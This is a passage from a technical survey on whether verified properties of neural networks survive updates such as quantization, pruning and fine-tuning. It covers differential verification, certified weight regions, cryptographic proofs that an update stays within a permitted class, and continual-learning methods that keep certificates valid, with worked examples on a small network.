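*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened ReluDiff's bounds. ReluDiff often replaces an unstable pair's difference with a plain interval, which discards how the difference depends on the inputs. NeuroDiff uses sloped linear bounds instead. It also gives the differences of some unstable pairs their own symbols, so the terms can cancel when one later neuron adds such a difference and another subtracts it.

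Sloped bounds alone reduce the figure for the small network to 0.525. At x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 is largest, they show that the difference in h2 is at most 0.05 instead of 0.1. That is still slightly too much, so the verifier has to divide the input region:

| Method, with 10% growth | Largest fall in y that it allows |
|---|---|
| Subtract the exact output ranges | 2.42 |
| Track differences with intervals | 0.63 |
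| Track differences with sloped bounds | 0.525 |
| The same, with x1 split at 0.5 | 0.49 |
| True value | 0.42 |

After the split, property B carries over. Verifying the new network directly with linear bounds and the same split would prove only that y is at least 0.18, which isn't enough. The comparison succeeds because it reuses the old margin, which came from the harder search.

Both tools estimate which input most affects the difference between the networks, and split that one. The input that most affects the outputs themselves may be a poor choice if it changes both networks' outputs in the same way.

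### Results on rounded weights

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks with 300 to 4,096 hidden neurons, using a mild update that cut the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. ReluDiff proved its target bound in 745 of 842 cases, while ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly fewer. For one property of the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal had to examine more than 66 million pieces of the input region and ReluDiff about 66,000. On the largest digit classifier, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255.

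On that classifier, with the same variation of 3 grey levels, a single pass of NeuroDiff bounded the difference by 0.20 on average, about a third of the 0.59 given by an improved version of ReluDiff. On ACAS Xu, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, Paulsen and Wang tried to prove that the difference stays below 0.01. They succeeded in 138 of 143 cases with NeuroDiff and in 91 with the improved ReluDiff.

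These results don't show how many robustness proofs would carry over. The tests used fixed tolerances, such as 1 for digit classifiers whose scores typically run from −10 to 10, instead of margins from earlier proofs. ReluDiff also checks only the target class's score, so another class's score could rise above it even if the target's score stays within the tolerance.

*QEBVerif* covers a harder kind of quantization that also rounds the values passed between layers. Each layer then adds a new rounding error. A quantized neuron also has a maximum value as well as a minimum of zero, which raises the number of combinations for a pair from nine to 18. In the paper's small 4-bit example, the largest error is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the values between layers are rounded too.

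QEBVerif starts by tracking differences as ReluDiff does. If the resulting bound is too loose, it encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program and gives this to an exact solver, along with the difference ranges already found. This makes the method complete. The tests covered networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits per number. Like ReluDiff, QEBVerif bounds only the predicted class's score, so its error bound can't by itself prove that the class stays the same.

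### Asking for the same class

Developers of a classifier may not care how much the scores move as long as the chosen class stays the same. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call this Top-1 equivalence. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks both networks and their difference with linear expressions in shared symbols. Bounding the difference made the tool slower and slightly less successful at proving Top-1 equivalence, although they had expected it to help.

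This may be because a region can contain inputs where the old network's two highest scores are nearly tied. The margin there is close to zero, so even a tiny shift could change the class, and knowing that the shift is tiny doesn't rule that out. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification whatever kind of bounds a tool uses.

Their alternative requires agreement only where the old network is confident. A classifier usually turns its scores s into confidences with the softmax function, which divides each exponential by the sum of them all. If class c has confidence of at least p, then (1 − p)·exp(s_c) is at least p times the sum of the rivals' exponentials. It is therefore at least p·exp(sⱼ) for any single rival j, and

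s_c − sⱼ ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)).

A confidence of 0.9 guarantees a lead of about 2.2, and 0.99 guarantees about 4.6. At 0.5 the guaranteed lead is zero, which brings back the original problem. The threshold provides a margin without an earlier proof, so the verifier can work on large regions instead of small boxes around chosen images. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the old network was unsure, and it treats the old network's confident answers as correct.

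Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks, with 40 to 160 hidden neurons, that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and trained the rest for up to one more pass through the data. Out of 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples. VeryDiff proved 77, and α,β-CROWN, working on a combined network, proved 18. Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising, since the accuracy of some pruned networks fell from about 75% to below 40%.

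### Networks trained further after pruning

VeryDiff's tests include some of the few results on networks that gradient descent has changed. The table shows how many queries the tool proved with and without tracking the difference between the networks, with a two-minute limit per query.

| Networks and update | What VeryDiff tried to prove | Queries | Proved with tracking | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
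| ACAS Xu, 5% to 30% of neurons pruned | Scores differ by less than 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | Scores differ by less than 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then trained further | Scores differ by less than 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| The same networks, with fewer large regions | Same class | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff found counterexamples for nearly all the other queries, so the networks did differ by more than the tolerance. On the digit classifiers that had further training, tracking the difference more than quadrupled the number of proofs, but the tool still proved only 15% of the queries. It proved a much higher share in the earlier digit row. Further training isn't the only reason for that gap, because the networks in the lower rows also lost far more of their weights and included a larger one with 3,072 hidden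 neurons.

The method helps most when the weights have changed little. On small networks that classify rice grains, tracking the difference made proofs over 100 times as fast in the median case when the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20, and the speedup shrank as that total grew. The speedup was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, partly because approximation errors build up with depth.

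Retraining from scratch is even worse, because neurons in the same position no longer correspond. If the small network's two hidden neurons swap places, a tool that pairs neurons by position computes that h1 falls by up to 2 and h2 rises by up to 2. With plain intervals, it can only bound the output change by 2, even though the output doesn't change at all.

### Guarantees for most inputs

Two networks cannot be proved to stay within ε of each other across a region if their outputs differ by more than ε on even one input. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, consider this too strict for compressed networks and instead ask what share of the region's inputs meet the ε limit. A developer might require 99% of inputs, measured by volume, to meet it.

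SimCert first computes linear lower and upper bounds on the difference, much as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the input as random and uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the probability that the difference exceeds ε. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how widely a quantity can range. Bernstein's inequality also uses the quantity's variance, which tends to be small when two networks are similar.

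Li and colleagues give an example with one input variable x, uniform on [−1, 1], where the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. For a tolerance of ε = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within the tolerance for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Both figures are much lower than the 78% that direct calculation guarantees from the same two lines, since the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56. The inequalities are useful when there are hundreds of input variables, because the direct calculation is then harder.

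SimCert handles pruned networks by replacing each removed neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero. Paulsen and Wang had already pointed out that NeuroDiff can represent pruned connections and removed neurons by setting weights to zero, although Li and colleagues present SimCert's approach as something earlier differential tools lacked.

If a bound on the difference between the networks is guaranteed for only 99% of inputs, combining it with the old margin shows that the new network satisfies the property on at least 99% of the region, but doesn't prove it for the whole region. This may be enough if faults come from random noise, but an attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 1%.

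### Updates that are meant to change behaviour

Compression is supposed to preserve a network's behaviour, so it makes sense to aim for a new network that behaves much like the old one. Fine-tuning is usually meant to change that behaviour. If a developer trains a classifier on examples it used to get wrong, a proof that the new network always agrees with the old one would show that the training had failed.

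The comparison can be limited to inputs where the old behaviour should remain. A developer who fine-tunes a driving network on night-time images could still require the new network's outputs to stay close to the old network's around the daytime images used in the original verification. The comparison can also be limited to part of the output. If a specification only forbids the network from reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the verifier only needs to bound the change in the margin between the stop-sign and speed-limit scores.

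This works less well when the new examples fall inside the verified region. The earlier fine-tuning step on the small network was meant to lower the output at (1, 0.5) by 0.5, which is the entire margin of property B, and it made the property false.

Part of the old result can still be reused. On the half of the square where x1 is at most 0.5, the old output was at least 1.5, so the margin there is 1. The fine-tuned output is at most 0.37 lower on that half, so property B still holds there. The developer has to verify only the other half directly, where the verifier will find the counterexample.

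## Can a property be proved for every network near the verified one?

Differential verification can't start until the developer has the new network. A verifier can instead prove the specification in advance for every weight setting in a region around the current weights. The result is a certified weight region. After an update, the developer only has to check that the new weights are inside it. If the region gives each weight its own interval, this check takes two comparisons per weight.

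The proof applies to any weights in the region, whatever caused the change. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists causes besides deliberate updates, including attackers flipping bits in memory, transient faults in avionics and space electronics, and variation between analog devices. If the new weights are outside the region, the developer needs another method.

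### Propagating intervals for weights and inputs

Wei and Liu's online verifier used weight intervals to prepare for updates. Ordinary interval propagation multiplies a known weight by an uncertain value, but over a weight region both are uncertain. If w lies in [w_L, w_U] and z lies in [z_L, z_U], the minimum and maximum of wz are among the four products w_L·z_L, w_L·z_U, w_U·z_L and w_U·z_U, so the verifier computes all four and keeps the smallest and the largest. The rest works as it does for known weights, except that the bias is also an interval. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

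These bounds widen faster than bounds for uncertain inputs alone. Write the weight as w ± δ and the value as z ± ρ. The product can then differ from wz by up to

|w|·ρ + |z|·δ + ρ·δ.

With known weights, only the first term remains. Every layer adds the second term, even if the incoming value is exact. The third term grows with the uncertainty from earlier layers.

In a chain of ten one-neuron layers with every weight equal to 1, an input in [0.9, 1.1] produces an output in [0.9, 1.1]. If the input is exactly 1 but each weight can vary by 10%, the output can be anywhere from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59.

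That spread is real because the region contains networks with those outputs. In wider networks, interval arithmetic also adds errors because it treats neurons as independent. Uncertainty in early weights widens the output bounds most because it passes through the most layers. A certified region for a deep network may therefore allow almost no change to the early layers.

### Tighter bounds, applied to property B

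Linear bounds can keep some of the relationships that intervals lose, but a product of two uncertain quantities isn't linear. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, handled this with McCormick's inequalities:

- wz ≥ w_L·z + z_L·w − w_L·z_L
- wz ≤ w_U·z + z_L·w − w_U·z_L

The first inequality follows from (w − w_L)(z − z_L) ≥ 0 and the second from (w_U − w)(z − z_L) ≥ 0. Both right-hand sides are linear in w and z, so the verifier can carry them from layer to layer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) explicitly extends CROWN to weights and biases that lie in intervals.

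In the small network, let each of the six connection weights vary independently by a fraction r, and keep the biases fixed. The inputs x1 and x2 are never negative, so the second inequality simply replaces each weight with its upper limit. The input to h1 is at most (1 + r)(x1 + x2), and the input to h2 is at most (1 + r)·x1 − (1 − r)·x2. The output weights can grow in size to 1 + r, so

y ≥ 3 − (1 + r)(h1 + h2).

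The verifier then splits on the sign of h2's input, which is still sound because every combination of an input and a network falls into one of the two cases:

- If h2's input is negative, h1 + h2 is at most 2 + 2r.
- If it is zero or positive, h1 + h2 is at most 2(1 + r)·x1 + 2r·x2, which is at most 2 + 4r.

The output is therefore at least 3 − (1 + r)(2 + 4r). Property B (y is at least 0.5) holds as long as (1 + r)(2 + 4r) is at most 2.5, which allows r up to about 7.9%. The table gives the largest r, rounded down, for each method:

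| Method | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8.0% | No proof |
| Linear bounds | 15.3% | 0% |
| Linear bounds with a split on h2 | 21.8% | 7.9% |

The last row is exact, because one network in the region reaches the bound at x1 = x2 = 1. With r = 10%, that network has an output of 3 − 1.1·2.4 = 0.36 and violates property B. Five of its weights have grown by 10%, but the weight on x2 in h2 has shrunk by 10%, so x1 and x2 no longer cancel. Property B therefore cannot be proved for the whole 10% region. It does hold for the update in that region that scales all six weights by 1.1, which has a lowest output of 0.58.

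The region's shape therefore matters as well as its size. Lowering either weight into h1 can only raise y, so the region could extend without limit in that direction. To also include the scaled network, the region would have to constrain the weights jointly instead of giving each an independent interval.

Limits for single layers don't necessarily hold when the layers change together. Property B holds for variations of up to 12.5% if only the first layer changes, and up to 25% if only the two output connections change. When both layers change, the limit is 7.9%.

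One split was enough for an exact answer here, but larger networks are harder. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, a network with known weights is linear, but one with uncertain weights is a polynomial because weights from successive layers multiply. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for a whole box of weights is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems about whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. Splitting every ReLU therefore doesn't guarantee an exact answer when the weights are uncertain.

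### Certified radii for deeper networks

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, looked for the largest ε such that a classifier keeps assigning a given image to the same class when every weight in a layer moves by up to ε. If only one layer changes, the values entering it are known, so its weighted sums are linear in its weights. The method then computes linear bounds through the later layers and uses bisection to find the largest ε that these bounds can certify. If a later layer changes too, the method switches to intervals from that layer on.

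The table shows results for the last four layers of ten-layer networks. The "attack" columns give the largest change to any weight in an attack that made the network misclassify chosen images.

| Layer | Digits: certified radius | Digits: attack | CIFAR-10: certified radius | CIFAR-10: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
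| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but the certified radius probably shrinks at those layers mostly because the bounds loosen with each extra layer. Between layer 10 and layer 7, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of more than 4,000 on both datasets, while the size of the attack shrinks by a factor of 1.7 on digits and 4.2 on CIFAR-10. The radii also apply to one exact image at a time, and a specification that covers a region of inputs would allow only smaller changes to the weights.

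Tsai and colleagues extended their bound for a single changed layer to changes in every layer. They add up the layers' errors, calculating each from the largest inputs the layer could receive after the earlier layers change. In the small network, the first layer contributes 4r and the output layer contributes r(2 + 4r). The total, 6r + 4r², is exactly how far the lowest output falls. In a deep network, the norms of all later layers multiply each error, so the bound can prove the property only for small changes.

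Training can increase this tolerance. Tsai and colleagues penalised the worst-case error and large weight norms while training a four-layer digit classifier. This roughly doubled a score that summarises accuracy under weight attacks of different sizes. When they quantised each weight to two bits, the classifier lost a third as much accuracy as one trained without the penalties. These experiments measured accuracy but did not certify larger regions.

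*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates the smallest weight change that produces a chosen change in the output. If a layer receives the vector z and its weighted sums have to change by the vector d, the smallest change to its weights has size ‖d‖/‖z‖, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For property B and the small network's output layer, this formula gives 0.25, the same limit that Ugare and colleagues' theorem gives for the last layer.

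In a five-layer test network, switching the class of one input required a change of at least 0.42 to the first layer or about 0.10 to either of the last two. When Evans and Tanner trained the fourth layer to switch the class, the smallest successful change was 0.110, just above the theoretical minimum of 0.104. Later layers were also more sensitive in the language model Phi-2, according to an approximate version of the calculation. The pattern varies between networks, but these results are further evidence that tiny certified radii don't necessarily mean that early layers are fragile.

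Evans and Tanner handle changes to several layers at once with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the class scores can move as the weights change. If the correct class scores γ higher than the next class, the predicted class can't change until the weights have moved by at least γ/(√2·L). For one image on the classifier ResNet18, γ was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the prediction was guaranteed for weight changes smaller than 0.0032. Pruning changed the prediction only once the weights had moved by 0.091, about 29 times as far, even though the network had been trained to misclassify after pruning.

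Evans and Tanner call the limit provable, but they estimated L from derivatives at particular weight settings. A proof would need a value of L that holds throughout the region between the old and new weights.

### Safe regions for Bayesian networks

Wicker and colleagues developed weight regions for a different purpose. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Its probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn from this distribution satisfies the specification on the whole input region. That equals the total probability of all the safe weight settings, so certified regions give a lower bound. The method has four steps:

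1. Draw a weight setting at random from the distribution.
2. Put a box around it, with wider intervals for weights that vary more.
3. Propagate the input region and the box through the network, and keep the box if the specification holds.
4. Repeat this many times, merge overlapping boxes and add up their probabilities.

If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, so a box over many weights must be wide to contain much of the probability. With a million normally distributed weights and intervals that extend three standard deviations either side of the mean, each interval contains 99.7% of its weight's probability, but the whole box contains practically none. For a single box to contain 90%, the intervals must extend about 5.3 standard deviations either side.

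Wicker and colleagues used interval bounds to prove a probabilistic safety of at least 97.4% for one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons, which took 136 seconds. Linear bounds raised this to 98.0% but took 723 seconds. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound exceeded 90% for more than half of 100 test images, but each pixel could vary by only 0.001, compared with 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer.

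Later methods improved the bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also finds weight regions that are certain to be unsafe, which gives an upper bound on the probability of safety. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) enlarges its boxes step by step. On digit classifiers, it needed eight expansions to reach a meaningful lower bound and at most 13 to reach its best one.

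*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) applies weight regions to models that several parties train separately and then combine. Each party can check its own regions first, but the combined regions still have to be verified.

*SafeAdapt* traces the certification of weight regions back to this Bayesian work. A developer could reuse the boxes for updates, because any weights inside one of them satisfy the specification. The probabilities don't carry over in the same way, because fine-tuning on new data doesn't draw weights from the old distribution. A lower bound of 98% therefore doesn't mean that an update has a 98% chance of being safe.

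### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Most measurements of real updates come from language models, which are far larger than the networks with certified regions. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) measures the size of an update as a fraction of the norm of all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved the weights by about 10%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by 0.01% to 0.1%. A stretch of pretraining moved them by about a third.

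*TopoTuner* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on school maths problems changed each weight by an average of 12.6% in Qwen3-8B and 26.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Weights close to zero can inflate this average, since even a small change to them is a large percentage. Only 15% of Qwen's weights and 28% of Llama's moved by more than a millionth.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning changed the attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by a total of 10.4, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over roughly 360 million weights, that is about 0.0005 each. A change of that size would fit within the certified radii that Weng and colleagues found for output layers, but it is over 100 times larger than those for layer 7. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and weight scale.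 Some weights will also have moved much further than 0.0005, and a box covers an update only if every weight stays inside it.

A developer can shorten the distance by lowering the learning rate. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found the two roughly proportional in experiments with a small language model. But a shorter distance doesn't reduce the effect on behaviour by the same proportion. *What a Weight Update Buys* measures the ratio of an update's effect on a model's outputs to the effect of a random weight change of the same size. In supervised fine-tuning, doubling the distance divided this ratio by about 1.6 to 3.2, so smaller updates had more effect for their size.

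Another option is to calculate which weights training could reach, instead of choosing a region and hoping that training stays inside it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from weight intervals that contain the result of training on any dataset that differs from the original in up to k examples. It propagates a test input through the network using these intervals to bound the loss of every network within them. This method is better suited to retraining after a few records have changed than to fine-tuning on a new dataset.

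### Proving that an update stayed within a permitted class

Checking that new weights are inside a region is difficult if the company that fine-tuned the model keeps them secret. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed cryptographic proofs for this situation. The provider of the original model and the company that fine-tunes it each publish a commitment, a short record that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. The company then proves that the difference between the two sets, Δ, belongs to an agreed class. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. There are three classes:

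- **Norm-bounded updates** have a size of at most ε. The check multiplies every entry of Δ by a random sign, adds up the results, and requires the total to stay below a threshold. It repeats this with new random signs.
- **Low-rank updates** include the adapters that developers often use for language models. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r products, each of a column and a row. The check writes the matrices as polynomials and tests this equation at a random point, where a false claim almost never passes.
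- **Sparse updates** change at most k weights. The company commits to a list of the changed weights and their new values, and the check compares random weighted sums of the claimed and actual changes.

The norm check appears weaker than its theorem states. With 40 repetitions and an error probability of 0.005, any update that passes should have a size of at most about 1.35ε under the theorem, but the formula for the threshold gives 4.4ε. If only one weight changes, every signed sum equals plus or minus the size of that change, so a change of 4ε would always pass. In the experiments, the check rejected 498 of 500 updates of size 1.5ε, although a threshold of 4.4ε should reject only about one in eight of them. Anyone using the published formula would need a certified region that allows for updates of at least 4.4ε.

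Shang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with rank-8 adapters. They required a rank of at most 8 for the attention matrices, a norm of at most 3 for the feed-forward matrices, and at most 200 changed weights in the token embedding. The proof took 6.2 minutes to create and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of weight changes. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these times and sizes would differ in a deployed version.

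These proofs don't show how the updated model behaves, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. In the small network, changing the output weight on h1 from −1 to −1.3 is a rank-one change to a single weight, with a norm of only 0.3, but it lowers y to 0.4 at x1 = x2 = 1, which violates property B. The low-rank and sparse classes don't limit the size of a change, so an update in either class can alter the outputs by any amount.

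A norm bound can guarantee behaviour if it is small enough to keep the weights inside a certified region. In the small network with fixed biases, a sound proof that the update's norm is at most 0.079 would establish property B, because no weight could then have moved by more than 7.9%. The company could prove the bound without disclosing the new weights. For GPT-2, the region would have to include every update with a norm of up to 3 in each feed-forward matrix, so a single weight could move by 3. Verifiers can't yet handle the full model even when its weights are fixed.

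## Can retraining be constrained so that verified properties survive?

A developer who has a certified weight region can enforce it during training by clipping. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. Clipping works with any training method, and it is safer than waiting until training ends to check whether the new weights are inside the region, because fine-tuning often moves them too far.

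In the small network, property B (y is at least 0.5) holds as long as the six connection weights stay within 7.9% of their original values and the biases don't change. The earlier fine-tuning step lowered the output at (1, 0.5) from 1 to 0.504, close to its target of 0.5, but made property B false. Clipping the fine-tuned network to these limits returns the three biases to their original values and moves one connection weight from −1.09 to −1.079. The output at (1, 0.5) is then 0.71, and the lowest output in the square is 0.65, so property B holds.

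More training can't close the remaining gap, because no network in the box outputs less than 0.59 at (1, 0.5). Networks that meet both the target and property B, such as one that always outputs 0.5, are outside the box.

### Nested boxes for a series of tasks

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced InterContiNet, which trains one network on a series of tasks without keeping the old data. It gives each weight an interval with a centre and a radius, and trains on each task in two phases:

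1. It trains the centres in the usual way and leaves the radii alone.
2. It fixes the centres, starts with the widest radii allowed, and shrinks them until interval bounds show that every network in the box classifies enough of the training examples correctly.

For the next task, the new box has to fit inside the old one. If a weight's old interval has centre W* and radius ε*, the new centre is

W = W* + tanh(μ)·ε*.

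Since tanh(μ) is always between −1 and 1, W stays inside the old interval for any μ, without clipping. The final weights are inside every earlier box, so the guarantee for each task still holds.

The developer sets a threshold, which is the share of a task's accuracy that later training must preserve. A lower threshold leaves a larger box for later tasks. On a set of clothing images, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, so a threshold of 95% guaranteed that its accuracy on that task would never fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. Even with a threshold of 5%, measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%, so the interval bounds greatly overstate how much the network forgets.

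The table compares InterContiNet with two methods that offer no guarantee. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises differences between the new network's outputs and the old one's. Each dataset was divided into five tasks of two classes, and the figures are average accuracy over all five tasks after training on the last one.

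| Dataset and setting | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, network knows which task it faces | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Digits, two labels shared by all tasks | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Digits, all ten classes | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, network knows which task it faces | 72.6% | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two labels shared by all tasks | 69.5% | 70.3% | 77.0% |
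| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 19.1% | 11.8% | 13.9% |

InterContiNet mostly matched or beat EWC, so its guarantee caused little loss of accuracy compared with a similar method. Both were far behind a network trained on all the data at once, which reached 98.5% accuracy on the ten digits and 82.7% on the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

InterContiNet's guarantee covers accuracy on the training examples, not every input in a region. It also can't handle batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using running averages, because nobody can bound what those averages will be after later training.

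### Searching for the largest certified box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that InterContiNet stops at the first valid box it finds, which may be much smaller than necessary. Their method looks for the largest valid box. They use the term "locally invariant domain" for any connected region of weights that all satisfy a requirement.

Let |T| be the size of a box T, let g(T) be an upper bound on the average error of any network in it, and let δ be the highest error allowed. The search adjusts the ends of the box to increase

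|T| + λ·(δ − g(T)).

During the search, the penalty weight λ rises when g(T) exceeds the limit δ and falls when g(T) is below it. A box that grows too large therefore incurs a growing penalty until it shrinks. The search may still end with g(T) slightly above δ, so a separate check certifies the final box.

After several tasks, the weights have to stay in the intersection of all the boxes. The examples used for certification are also only a sample of the inputs the network will receive. To guarantee accuracy on new inputs from the same source with probability 1 − β, the developer has to subtract √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the accuracy certified on N examples. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 1.5 percentage points. The correction is valid only if the examples were not used to choose the box.

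On digit images, the boxes that allowed the best performance on a second task appeared early in the search, before the largest box. Later, the search mainly widened intervals for weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them during training.

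A few examples from the next task help much more, because the developer can use them to estimate which weights that task needs and let only those vary. Freezing the other 82.5% of the weights raised average accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%. Without those examples, the best average was 39%. Results varied widely between runs in both cases.

Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with this method, including 13 for the search, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

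### Clipping the updates of a reinforcement-learning agent

*SafeAdapt* applies the same search to agents that choose actions in a game. The developer supplies a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead straight to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice. The method has three steps:

1. List every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
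2. Search for a large box of weights in which every network prefers a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task with PPO, and clip the weights back into the box after each update.

The second step needs a condition that is easy to bound. The network gives each action a probability. Suppose a state has M safe actions and their probabilities add up to more than M/(M + 1). Then the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(M + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1), so the most likely action overall is safe. This is stricter than necessary, because an agent with one safe action at 0.4 and two unsafe actions at 0.3 each chooses safely but does not meet the condition.

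The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every listed state has a safe action, and that the original agent passes the test. It also assumes greedy deployment, meaning the agent always takes its most likely action. An agent that sampled actions according to their probabilities could still choose an unsafe one.

The table gives averages over ten runs. A "dangerous state" is one with at least one unsafe action.

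| Game and method | Old task: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
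| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) failed to keep every state safe because its penalty is only one term in the loss, and a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

In these small games, SafeAdapt learned the new task as well as unrestricted training did, but its agents got worse at the old one. In Poisoned Apple, the original agent earned 1.96 on the old task, and the adapted agent stayed safe but earned less than half of that. The box protects only the property used to compute it. It doesn't make the agent safe on the new task, where the holes or poisoned apples are in different places.

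Frozen Lake is also a favourable test because the agent's input identifies the map, so one network can learn separate behaviour for each. The restriction first reduced performance on an 8-by-8 map, where SafeAdapt's agents completed the new task in 88% of cases and the other methods' agents always did. On the old version of that map, EWC's agents chose safe actions in 79% of the dangerous states, but only 12% of their runs were safe.

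### Repairing certificates during training

A box of weight values certified in advance has to cover every network that training could produce, including many that it never reaches. Pham and Sun's method, certified continual learning, lets the weights move more freely and uses the stored certificates to guide training and repair the result. Each certificate consists of a range for each neuron, computed by the verifier DeepPoly. The method has three parts.

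Before training, one method draws up to ten random inputs from the region of each verified property, labels them with the old network's outputs, and adds them to the new training data. It limits the number because too many artificial examples could distort what the network learns.

Training penalizes the network whenever an example in a verified region pushes a neuron outside its stored range.

After each pass through the data, the method checks the certificates layer by layer. If a certificate fails, it runs the verifier again. If verification also fails, it tries to repair the network by changing biases. Suppose a neuron's stored range is [l, u] and its new weighted sum, without the bias, ranges from s to t. Any bias that is at least l − s and at most u − t puts the neuron back in its stored range.

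The repair is impossible if the new sum's range is wider than the stored range. After the fine-tuning step on the small network, the sum for h1 without its bias covers [0, 2.09], which no bias can shift to fit within [0, 2]. The method then widens the stored range as far as the property permits. For property A (y is at least −0.5), the upper limits for h1 and h2 can rise to 2.09 and 1.06. With both hidden biases back at zero, y is at least 2.94 − 1.09·2.09 − 1.03·1.06 = −0.43, so the certificate is valid again.

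Pham and Sun relax ranges only in the output layer, to limit the damage to accuracy. If the repair still fails, the method drops the certificate. It therefore can't guarantee in advance that a property will survive, but any certificate it keeps is valid.

They tested the method on 42 ACAS Xu networks with one property each, two image classifiers with 25 robustness properties each, and an income classifier trained on census data. The income classifier had ten fairness properties, which require the same answer for two people who differ only in gender. The image classifiers had to learn five new classes and gained extra neurons to do so. Each table cell gives the number of properties kept and the accuracy after retraining.

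| Network | Ordinary retraining | With synthesized data only | Full method | Full method and 20% of the old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 37 of 42, 89.3% | 41 of 42, 89.5% | 42 of 42, 89.4% | 42 of 42, 90.7% |
| Digits | 0 of 25, 46.9% | 25 of 25, 75.3% | 25 of 25, 74.7% | 25 of 25, 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 25, 37.0% | 25 of 25, 29.6% | 25 of 25, 33.0% | 25 of 25, 39.8% |
| Census | 10 of 10, 81.9% | 10 of 10, 83.5% | 10 of 10, 82.6% | 10 of 10, 84.1% |

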